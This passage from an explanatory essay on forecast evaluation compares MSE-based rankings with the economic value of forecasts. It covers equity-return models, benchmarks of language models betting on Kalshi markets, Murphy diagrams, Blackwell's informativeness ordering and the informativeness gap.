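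Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, reach a similar conclusion from squared errors. As they add parameters, the ridgeless model's MSE rises to a peak when there are as many parameters as months, and then falls, but it never drops below that of the historical average. They prove that if the predictors contain no information about returns, the best amount of shrinkage is infinite, which turns the model into the historical average. When they centre the features around their means, the model's forecasting power disappears. They conclude that its earlier success came from its correlation with the historical average.

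However, comparing MSEs cannot settle the dispute, because under Guo and Wachter's formula a simple predictor with a little real information would also be expected to have a higher MSE than the historical average. Guo and colleagues' test with centred features is more informative because it addresses the trading results directly.

Other critics have questioned how Kelly and colleagues measured performance. According to Nagel, Berk objected that the reported Sharpe ratios were averages over 1,000 random sets of features, so no investor could have earned them. Buncic found that more complex models no longer do better if one averages the forecasts before measuring performance. In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the challenges have little bearing on the original theory or findings. By Nagel's account, they answer Buncic by arguing that averaging many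 simple models effectively creates a complex one. That is a reasonable defence of complexity in general, but it does not address Nagel's experiment with artificial returns.

*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses a similar set-up with 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on how predictable the data truly are. Whether a particular model can exploit that predictability is a separate question.

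For an investor, the dispute is mainly about the benchmark. In the historical data, the complex model was valuable compared with holding the market. But Nagel built a simple rule that performed about as well and accounted for most of the complex model's abnormal returns. The rule gives declining weights to the past 12 months' returns and invests less when the predictors are volatile. An investor who could use it for free would have had little reason to pay for a model with 12,000 parameters. R² is not a good guide to the strategy's profits under either benchmark.

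### Testing a performance fee

A performance fee is the share of wealth an investor would give up each period to use a model. An estimated fee can be positive by luck, and Michael McCracken and Giorgio Valente developed a statistical test for such fees. A simple case shows how a fee follows from the investor's portfolio rule and why it can be misleading.

Suppose the investor puts a share f/(λσ²) of wealth into the market, where f is the forecast return and σ² is the variance of the unpredictable part. Write m₁ and v₁ for the mean and variance of the portfolio's return with the model, and m₀ and v₀ for those with the benchmark. If the investor cares only about mean and variance, a fixed fee lowers the mean and leaves the variance unchanged, so the most they would pay is

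Φ = (m₁ − m₀) − (λ/2) × (v₁ − v₀)

One would expect Φ to rise as returns become more predictable, but it can fall and even turn negative. Let the expected return vary from month to month with a normal distribution around zero, and let s be its variance divided by σ². The model forecasts it perfectly, and the benchmark always forecasts zero, so the investor who uses the benchmark holds no stock. Working out the mean and variance of the portfolio's return gives

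Φ = (s − 2s²) / (2λ)

| s | R² of the model | Φ with λ = 4 | Fee with exponential utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 1.56% | 2.79% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0 | 5.07% |
| 1 | 50% | −12.5% | 8.66% |

The investor's expected gains are large in months when the forecast is strong and small when it is weak. The formula treats this variation as risk because it raises the variance of the portfolio's return. The portfolio rule accounts only for the risk within each month, so it does not reduce the position when the forecast is strong. With exponential utility, the fee is log(1 + s)/(2λ), which always rises with s. The negative fees therefore come from judging the investor by mean and variance alone. At the low levels of predictability found in monthly stock returns, the two fees are almost the same.

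Dividing a fee by its standard error tests whether it differs from zero, but this test often has low power, meaning that it is unlikely to detect a real difference. Suppose a model is worth 2% of wealth a year, and the yearly difference between its return and the benchmark's has a standard deviation of 10%. If the years are independent, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 155 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the fee. A fee of 5% would need about 25 years. These figures ignore the error in estimating the models, which complicates a real test.

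A test based on portfolio performance can be more powerful than one based on MSE. In Guo and Wachter's simulations, portfolio alphas detected weak predictability much better than the out-of-sample R² did.

### Language models in prediction markets

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) ranks large language models by both accuracy and betting return. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A Yes contract pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a No contract does the reverse. The results cover 1,367 events resolved before October 11, 2025, 76% of them about sports. Every model received the same news and market prices and gave a probability for each possible outcome.

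The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score. For returns, they simulated a bettor who spends 1 dollar on every contract market. If p is the model's probability of Yes, and the Yes and No contracts cost q and r, the bettor buys Yes if

p/q ≥ (1 − p)/r

and otherwise buys No. Each side of the formula is the average payoff per dollar according to the model, so this is the best rule for a risk-neutral bettor who believes the model and has to bet.

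The only thing about a forecast that affects the bettor's profit is whether it is above or below the market price. In an example from the paper, an event has a 60% chance of happening, and Yes and No contracts each cost 50 cents. A forecast of 45% has an expected Brier score of 0.26, which is better than the 0.33 for a forecast of 90%. But the 45% forecast leads the bettor to buy No, which returns an average of $0.80 per dollar bet, while the 90% forecast leads them to buy Yes, which returns $1.20.

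The 24 forecasters are 23 language models (including variants) and the market's own prices. The table shows eight of them. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Place | Return per dollar | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 1 | 0.943 ± 0.042 | 6 |
| Market prices | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 3 | 0.899 ± 0.043 | 10 |
| o3 | 0.188 ± 0.005 | 5 | 0.959 ± 0.109 | 5 |
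| Grok-4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 6 | 0.864 ± 0.052 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 ± 0.018 | 10 | 0.982 ± 0.093 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 ± 0.007 | 16 | 0.970 ± 0.104 | 2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 20 | 0.805 ± 0.040 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 ± 0.018 | 24 | 0.884 ± 0.058 | 14 |

The two rankings of the 23 models have a Spearman correlation of only about 0.15, calculated from the paper's full table. DeepSeek-R1's Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%, but its return was higher than Grok-4's.

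Much of this disagreement could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.1 ranks first by return, but its confidence interval overlaps that of every other model except Llama-4-Scout. The intervals are wide because a few long shots can greatly change the average. University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes a bet in which o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning when the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, and the bet returned about nine times the stake. In a record of 100 bets, one such win adds about 9 cents to the average return per dollar bet, more than the gap between first and tenth place in the ranking.

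None of the models made money on average. Yang and colleagues write that the leading models consistently earned higher returns than the market baseline, but in their table Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned less than the baseline. A bettor following the market's own probabilities lost about 10 cents per dollar, probably in part because the Yes and No contracts together can cost more than 1 dollar. The simulated bettor has to bet on every market, while a real one could skip a market when the model's probability was close to the price. Under the simulation's rule, a risk-neutral user who could keep the dollar instead would pay nothing for any of these models.

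### Risk-averse betting

The published rankings by return assume a risk-neutral bettor, but Yang and colleagues also derive the best bets for risk-averse ones. They use a family of utility functions with a coefficient γ, which is 0 for a risk-neutral bettor and 1 for one with logarithmic utility. In the Toronto example, with a forecast of 30%, a Yes price of 11 cents and a No price of 89 cents, the risk-neutral bettor spends the whole dollar on Yes. With γ = 0.5, the bettor spends about 60 cents on Yes and the rest on No. With logarithmic utility, the bettor spends 30 cents on Yes and 70 cents on No, matching the forecast probabilities.

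The bettor with logarithmic utility ends up with 2.73 dollars if Toronto wins and 79 cents if it does not. The bettor's utility is the logarithm of the model's probability for what happened, minus the logarithm of the market's probability. This bettor would therefore rank models by log score, and the size of the forecast would matter as well as whether it is above or below the market price. So a ranking by the returns of risk-averse bettors could differ considerably from the published one.

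Yang and colleagues give an example in which a risk-averse bettor prefers the forecaster with the worse Brier score. An event has a 50% chance of happening, and each contract costs 50 cents. Forecaster A always forecasts 0% or 100%. If A is wrong 1% of the time, its Brier score is 0.01. Forecaster B forecasts 67% three-quarters of the time and 0% otherwise. B is perfectly calibrated but has a worse Brier score of 0.17. A bettor with logarithmic utility who trusts A completely stakes everything each time and will sometimes lose it all, which has a utility of minus infinity.

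The objection about margins applies here too. A bettor who knew A's record could treat its 100% forecasts as 99% and its 0% forecasts as 1%. Betting on A's forecasts would then be worth as much as a guaranteed $1.89 per dollar, compared with $1.24 for B's. Risk aversion reverses the ranking only for a bettor who takes overconfident forecasts at face value.

Yang and colleagues also rank the models by Sharpe ratio, with o3 first and Claude Opus 4.1 fourteenth. This ranking is hard to interpret because every model lost money. If two models both lose 5 cents per dollar bet on average, and their returns have standard deviations of $1 and $5 per dollar bet, their Sharpe ratios are −0.05 and −0.01. The riskier model has the higher ratio, but any bettor who dislikes risk would prefer the less risky one.

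### Profit as a measure of forecasting skill

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) argues against ranking AI forecasters by profit, because profit also depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose the Alpha Score, the Brier score of the market's prices minus that of the model, so a model that copies the market scores zero. They calculate that detecting an average advantage of 0.02 over the market with 80% power takes about 350 resolved questions, and an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. For comparison, GPT-5's advantage over the market in Prophet Arena was 0.003.

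Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also report results from Prediction Arena, a separate project in which six leading models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, but losses on Polymarket, another exchange, averaged 1.1%. The researchers take this difference as evidence that profit is a poor measure of forecasting skill. This is a fair point when comparing forecasters, but someone deciding whether to let a model trade also needs to know about the difference between exchanges, which the Alpha Score leaves out.

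## When the two rankings must agree

Under some conditions, the model with the lower MSE must also be worth more to the user, who then doesn't need to calculate the models' monetary value. The narrowest conditions cover one user with a particular payoff. Broader conditions cover everyone who wants a forecast of the mean, or even every decision maker, but they apply to fewer pairs of forecasts.

### One user with a quadratic payoff

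Suppose the user's payoff is

π = K − γ × (a − y)²

where a is the action, y is the outcome, K is the payoff from exactly the right action, and γ is the cost of one unit of squared error. If the action equals the forecast, the average payoff is K − γ × MSE. A risk-neutral user would pay the difference between two models' average payoffs, so

δ = γ × (MSE of the benchmark − MSE of the model)

If γ is 0.02 euros per squared call, a model that lowers the MSE from 4,000 to 2,500 is worth 30 euros a day. Value is then γ times the reduction in MSE, so the two rankings are identical.

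Lukyanov and Ogorodnikov (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Forecasts*, use this payoff to study a market for forecasts, but their customers correct a forecast before acting on it. The forecasting service has an unknown, constant bias toward forecasting too high or too low. In one numerical example, if the bias is zero on average, the published forecast has an MSE of 3, while a customer who ignores it and always expects the average outcome has an MSE of 1. A customer who allows for the bias can still use the forecast to cut their MSE to 0.917, so it is worth 0.083γ to them. The forecast's value therefore depends on its MSE after correction.

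Each of the earlier reversals breaks at least one of these conditions:

| Example | What fails |
|---|---|
| Call centre models A, B and C; the shop | Shortages cost more than equal surpluses |
| Second production line; battery | The user chooses among a few actions, so large errors can be harmless |
| Steady and erratic models | The payoff is quadratic, but the user is risk averse |
| Return forecasts of ±0.5% and ±2%, traded on direction | The trader uses only the sign of the forecast |
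| Bastianin and colleagues' manager | Pay changes in steps and depends on percentage errors |

γ must also be the same every day. Suppose γ is 1 on ordinary days and 5 on holidays, and the two are equally common. One model misses by 3 on ordinary days and by 1 on holidays, so its MSE is 5 and its average cost is 7. Another misses by 1 on ordinary days and by 2 on holidays, so its MSE is lower, at 2.5, but its average cost is higher, at 10.5.

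Risk neutrality is not always necessary, because the quadratic term can itself represent the cost of risk. An investor who takes return forecasts at face value puts f/(λσ²) of wealth into the market, where σ² is the variance of the unpredictable part of the return. If the true expected return is m, the certainty equivalent for the month is

CE = [m² − (m − f)²] / (2λσ²)

Only f depends on the model, and the average of (m − f)² is the MSE minus σ². If σ² is constant and this risk-averse investor values each month separately, they rank models exactly by MSE. That is why the ±2% forecasts were worse than no model for the investor who took them at face value.

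Few real payoffs are exactly quadratic, but many are nearly so when errors are small. A smooth payoff is flat at its peak, so the cost of a small error is roughly proportional to the error squared. For example, under the cost function exp(e/100) − 1 − e/100, an under-forecast of 10 costs only 7% more than an over-forecast of 10, but an under-forecast of 200 costs almost four times as much as an over-forecast of 200. A user with smooth costs and accurate models can probably rely on the MSE. The approximation fails for the shop, because its costs have a kink at zero error.

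### All users who want a forecast of the mean

Different users may want the same kind of forecast and still weigh its errors differently. The loss functions in the Bregman family, under which the mean is the best forecast, have the form

L(y, f) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f) × (y − f)

where φ is any convex function, meaning one that curves upwards, and φ′ is its slope. Setting φ(x) = x² gives squared error.

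Patton proves that ranking two forecasters by MSE gives the same order as ranking them by any other loss function in this family if three conditions hold:

1. One forecaster knows everything the other knows, and more.
2. Neither forecaster's model contains estimation error, which comes from fitting its coefficients to limited data.
3. Both models have the correct form for the mean, given what each forecaster knows.

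The reason is fairly simple. When a forecast is correct given the forecaster's information, its errors average zero at every value of the forecast, so the last term of the loss averages zero. What remains is

E[L] = E[φ(y)] − E[φ(f)]

The first term is the same for both forecasters, so the one with the higher average φ(f) does better. The less informed forecaster forecasts the average of what the better informed one might forecast. For a convex function, the average of φ is at least φ of the average, so the better informed forecaster does at least as well for any convex φ. If one always forecasts 100 and the other correctly forecasts 90 or 110 with equal chance, the second has an MSE lower by 100.

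Patton then relaxed the conditions one at a time, using loss functions with a parameter a. The loss is squared error when a is zero. Errors at high values count more when a is positive, and errors at low values count more when a is negative.

To violate the third condition, Patton compared two oversimplified forecasts of a series that depends on its last five values. Repeating the last value was better under squared error, but averaging the last two was better when a was far from zero. To violate the second condition, Patton fitted a correct five-lag model and a smaller two-lag model to only 36 observations. The five-lag model was better when the loss was close to squared error, and the two-lag model was better when a was above about 0.4 or below about -0.4.

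Patton broke the first condition by giving two forecasters different information. One knew about a regular fluctuation of +1 or −1, and the other knew about a crisis that lowers the outcome by 5 in 5% of periods. Both used their information perfectly. Patton's figures imply an MSE of 2.19 for the first forecaster and 2 for the second, but the first ranks better when errors at high values count more.

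### Murphy diagrams

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* shows how to compare models under every loss function in the family at once. Each loss function is a weighted mixture of the single-threshold losses described earlier, so comparing the models at every threshold, θ, is enough. A Murphy diagram plots each model's average threshold loss against θ. If one model's curve is never above another's, that model does at least as well under every loss function suited to the mean. The area under each curve is half the model's MSE.

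Each threshold θ also describes an investor who can pay θ for a project that will return y and who invests if the forecast is above θ. The threshold loss is how much less the investor earns than someone who knew y in advance.

An example with invented figures shows how two curves can cross. A project returns 104 euros on average if there is no crisis, 10 more in a good season and 10 less in a bad one. A crisis reduces the return by 40. Good and bad seasons are equally likely, and the chance of a crisis is 10% in either. The season forecaster knows only the season, so it subtracts the average crisis loss of 4 and forecasts 110 in a good season and 90 in a bad one. The crisis forecaster knows only whether there will be a crisis, and forecasts 64 if there will be one and 104 if not. The season forecaster's MSE is 144 and the crisis forecaster's is 100.

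| Price of the project (θ) | Average loss, season forecaster | Average loss, crisis forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 80 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 95 | 1.05 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1.30 | 2.70 |
| 105 | 1.55 | 4.05 |

The curves cross at a price of 96.50. An investor who can buy at 100 earns 5 euros on average with the season forecaster and 3.60 with the crisis forecaster, although the crisis forecaster has the lower MSE. Adding a margin would not help, because for both forecasters, the outcomes that follow a given forecast already average to that forecast.

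A similar crossing appears in surveys of American inflation. Patton compared the median forecast of professional forecasters with that of consumers in the University of Michigan's survey over 136 quarters. The professionals were slightly better under squared error, but the consumers were better when a was above 0.5. Setting a = 0.5 gives a user with a threshold of 6% inflation about seven times the weight of one with a threshold of 2%. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* plots the Murphy diagram for nearly the same data. The professionals do better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because consumers better matched the high inflation before 1992. But the 95% confidence bands for the difference include zero at every threshold, so the reversal may be due to chance.

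In the same paper's comparison of recession forecasts over 186 quarters, professional forecasters did better than a model based on interest rates at every threshold. Another example uses artificial data, modelled on a real forecasting survey, in which ten forecasters gave probabilities for 21 events. One forecaster was at least as good as the other at every threshold in only three of the 45 pairs.

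When the curves cross, a provider that must publish one forecast cannot tell from the diagram which to choose. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) acknowledges this limit and suggests further work on choosing a loss function for each application. A user who knows their own threshold can still read from the plot which forecast is better for them.

### How often does one forecast win for everyone?

Patton concludes that in realistic forecasting, rankings usually depend on the loss function. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) likewise calls it a "rare situation" for one forecast to score better than another under every suitable loss function. Krüger and Ziegel (2018), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, are more optimistic because they find Patton's conditions stricter than necessary.

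The first case is calibrated forecasts. Numerical forecasts are calibrated if outcomes average 10 when the forecast is 10, and likewise for other values. One calibrated forecast f does at least as well as another under every loss function suited to the mean exactly when its average φ(f) is at least as high for every convex φ. This can happen even if neither forecaster knows what the other knows. For example, if the outcome is the sum of four independent quantities with the same distribution and a mean of zero, a forecaster who knows two of them beats one who knows only one of the other two.

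If the forecasts are also normally distributed, the one with the larger variance is always better for everyone who wants the mean. It has the lower MSE as well, because the MSE of a calibrated forecast is the variance of the outcome minus the variance of the forecast. The season and crisis forecasters are calibrated too, but the crisis forecaster's forecasts are far from normal because they include a rare drop of 40.

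The two rankings must also agree for some forecasts that are not calibrated. If two forecasters start from the same correct mean and add unrelated, symmetric noise, the one with less noise ranks higher under every loss function in the family. This could describe two models that use the same data but estimate their coefficients with different precision.

Krüger and Ziegel found some support in real data. They forecast the daily volatility of the Dow Jones index over 3,580 days, with one forecast based on the VIX, a measure of expected volatility taken from option prices, and another on past absolute returns. Both forecasts appeared calibrated. They found no evidence against the VIX forecast winning under every loss function, and rejected at the 1% level the hypothesis that the returns forecast wins under every one. They also compared professional inflation forecasts with two simple rules at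 five horizons. In six of the ten comparisons, the estimates met their conditions for the professionals to win under every loss function.

These results suggest that disagreement within the family is less common than Patton implies, at least when data are close to normal. A user whose outcomes include rare, large shocks has more reason to distrust the MSE. The agreement applies only to users who want the mean, so a shop that needs a quantile or an investor who also needs the variance cannot rely on it.

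### Blackwell's ordering

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information for all decision makers, including risk-averse ones. One source is more informative than another if every decision maker who makes the best use of each does at least as well with the first as with the second, whatever their decision and utility function.

Suppose one frost service is right 90% of the time and another 80%, whether or not frost comes. If a user of the 90% service reversed one in eight of its forecasts at random, the resulting forecasts would be right 7/8 × 90% + 1/8 × 10% = 80% of the time. The user could then act on them exactly as a user of the 80% service would and get the same payoffs with the same probabilities, and therefore the same expected utility under any utility function. There may also be a better way to use the 90% service, so it can never be worth less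 than the 80% service.

Blackwell proved that such copying is possible whenever one source is more informative than another. His ordering covers the problem of minimising squared error, so the more informative source gives an MSE at least as low as the other's, if each user forecasts the mean given what they have learned. The rankings by value and by MSE then agree for everyone, apart from ties.

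The ordering assumes that users interpret their forecasts correctly. The two models for the second production line are equally informative, because a user could work out demand exactly from either model's forecast. An optimal user would therefore value them equally, but the manager, who takes the forecasts at face value, does not.

Most pairs of sources cannot be ordered because each is better for some decision. Frost service X, which forecasts a 10% or 50% chance, is better for the grower who pays 45 euros for protection, but service Y, which forecasts 0% or 40%, is better for the grower who pays 8 euros. Adding noise to one service's forecasts cannot reproduce the other's. The same is true of the season and crisis forecasters, although someone who could see both forecasts would do at least as well as with either alone.

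For calibrated forecasts of a yes-or-no event, one forecast is more informative than another exactly when its Murphy curve is never above the other's. For these forecasts, the diagram covers every attitude to risk, because being more cautious only lowers a grower's threshold.

### The informativeness gap

Blackwell's ordering does not measure how much better one source is, and it does not cover miscalibrated forecasts. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, address both problems for yes-or-no events. Their informativeness gap from A to B is the largest payoff advantage that A can give over B in any decision:

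gap(A, B) = largest value of (average payoff with A − average payoff with B)

The payoff can be a utility, so the measure covers risk-averse users. Feng and colleagues keep the gap finite by considering only decisions in which each action's payoff differs by at most 1 depending on whether the event occurs. They also assume that users act as if the forecast probabilities were correct.

For calibrated forecasts, the gap is easy to compute. For each threshold t, let S(t) be the average of t − p over all forecasts, counting zero when the forecast probability p is above t. Then

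gap(A, B) = 2 × largest value of (S of A − S of B)

For the frost services, X has its largest advantage over Y at t = 0.4, where S is 0.15 for X and 0.10 for Y, so gap(X, Y) is 0.10. Y has its largest advantage at t = 0.1, where gap(Y, X) is 0.05. These gaps equal the differences in average earnings for a risk-neutral bettor who can buy or sell a contract that pays 1 euro if there is frost. At a price of 0.40, the bettor earns 0.20 on average with X and 0.10 with Y. At a price of 0.10, the bettor earns 0.20 with X and 0.25 with Y.

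Blackwell's ordering applies when the gap is zero in one direction and both forecasts are calibrated. Feng and colleagues compared four language models on ten weather and Bitcoin events, which gave 60 pairs, and few of these had a gap of exactly zero. But in more than 80% of pairs, one of the two gaps was at most 0.05, so any user who chose the right model of the pair would have lost at most 0.05 by not using the other.

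On one rain event, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a better Brier score than Qwen-Plus (0.232 against 0.252) but a slightly worse calibration error. Gemini's largest advantage was 0.215 and Qwen's was 0.082. On a Bitcoin event, Gemini and GPT-4o mini had almost equal Brier scores (0.284 and 0.283), but their largest advantages were 0.118 and 0.042. Feng and colleagues conclude that the gap helps when standard measures conflict or tie.

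That seems right for a provider who knows nothing about its users and wants to limit the harm from choosing the wrong model. It is less useful to someone who knows their own costs. Qwen was better than Gemini at low thresholds, so a user who acts on small chances of rain should have chosen Qwen. Both Bitcoin scores were worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, so even the better model may not have been worth using.

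Feng and colleagues also tested six methods for correcting miscalibrated probabilities. With temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, some possible user would have lost more than 0.05 in nearly half the cases. Using past errors to correct a forecast can therefore make it less valuable, even when the correction improves calibration.

### Publishing whole distributions

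A provider can avoid choosing one number for everyone by publishing the full probability distribution of the outcome. *Facets of Forecast Evaluation* (Jordan, 2016) describes a point forecast as a probability forecast that leaves out the uncertainty to make communication easier. From the distribution, the shop can get its quantile, the grower the chance of frost, and an investor the variance. A risk-averse user can calculate the expected utility of each action and choose the action with the highest.

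This makes a forecast useful to more people, but it does not settle which forecast is best, because scores for whole distributions can rank forecasts differently even when the scores are proper. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Patton proves that all proper scores give the same ranking under the three conditions above, and that the ranking may change if any of them fails.

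In one of Patton's simulations, the outcomes resembled daily stock returns, with large losses more common than large gains. One forecast was a normal distribution with a variance estimated from the past 100 days. The other used the past 100 returns as the distribution. The normal distribution scored better when the score weighted both tails equally, but the past returns scored better when it put most of its weight on large losses. An investor worried about a crash might therefore prefer the forecast based on past returns, despite its worse score under equal weighting.

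The Murphy diagram has no simple equivalent that covers every proper score for a distribution. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* explains that the threshold approach works for yes-or-no events but does not appear to extend to events with three or more possible outcomes. Krüger and Ziegel call it an open challenge to find the conditions under which one full distribution beats another.

Separate distributions for each period can also leave out information a user needs. Suppose the electricity price is equally likely to be 50 or 60 euros in each of two hours. If the two prices always match, a battery's owner earns nothing by charging in the first hour and discharging in the second. If they always differ, the owner can charge only when the first price is 50 and earn 10 euros per unit, or 5 on average when the times the battery stays idle are included. The hourly distributions are the same in both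 cases, so the owner needs a forecast of how the prices move together.

Patton recommends that whoever requests a forecast announce the exact loss function in advance. This is good advice for a single user, who can derive the loss function from their own payoff. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* agrees in principle but points out that weather services have too many users for one loss function, and that costs may be unknown or confidential. A provider in that position could publish its past forecast distributions alongside the outcomes. Each user could then calculate their own payoffs and willingness to pay without revealing their costs, although a user who mainly fears rare events would need a long archive.
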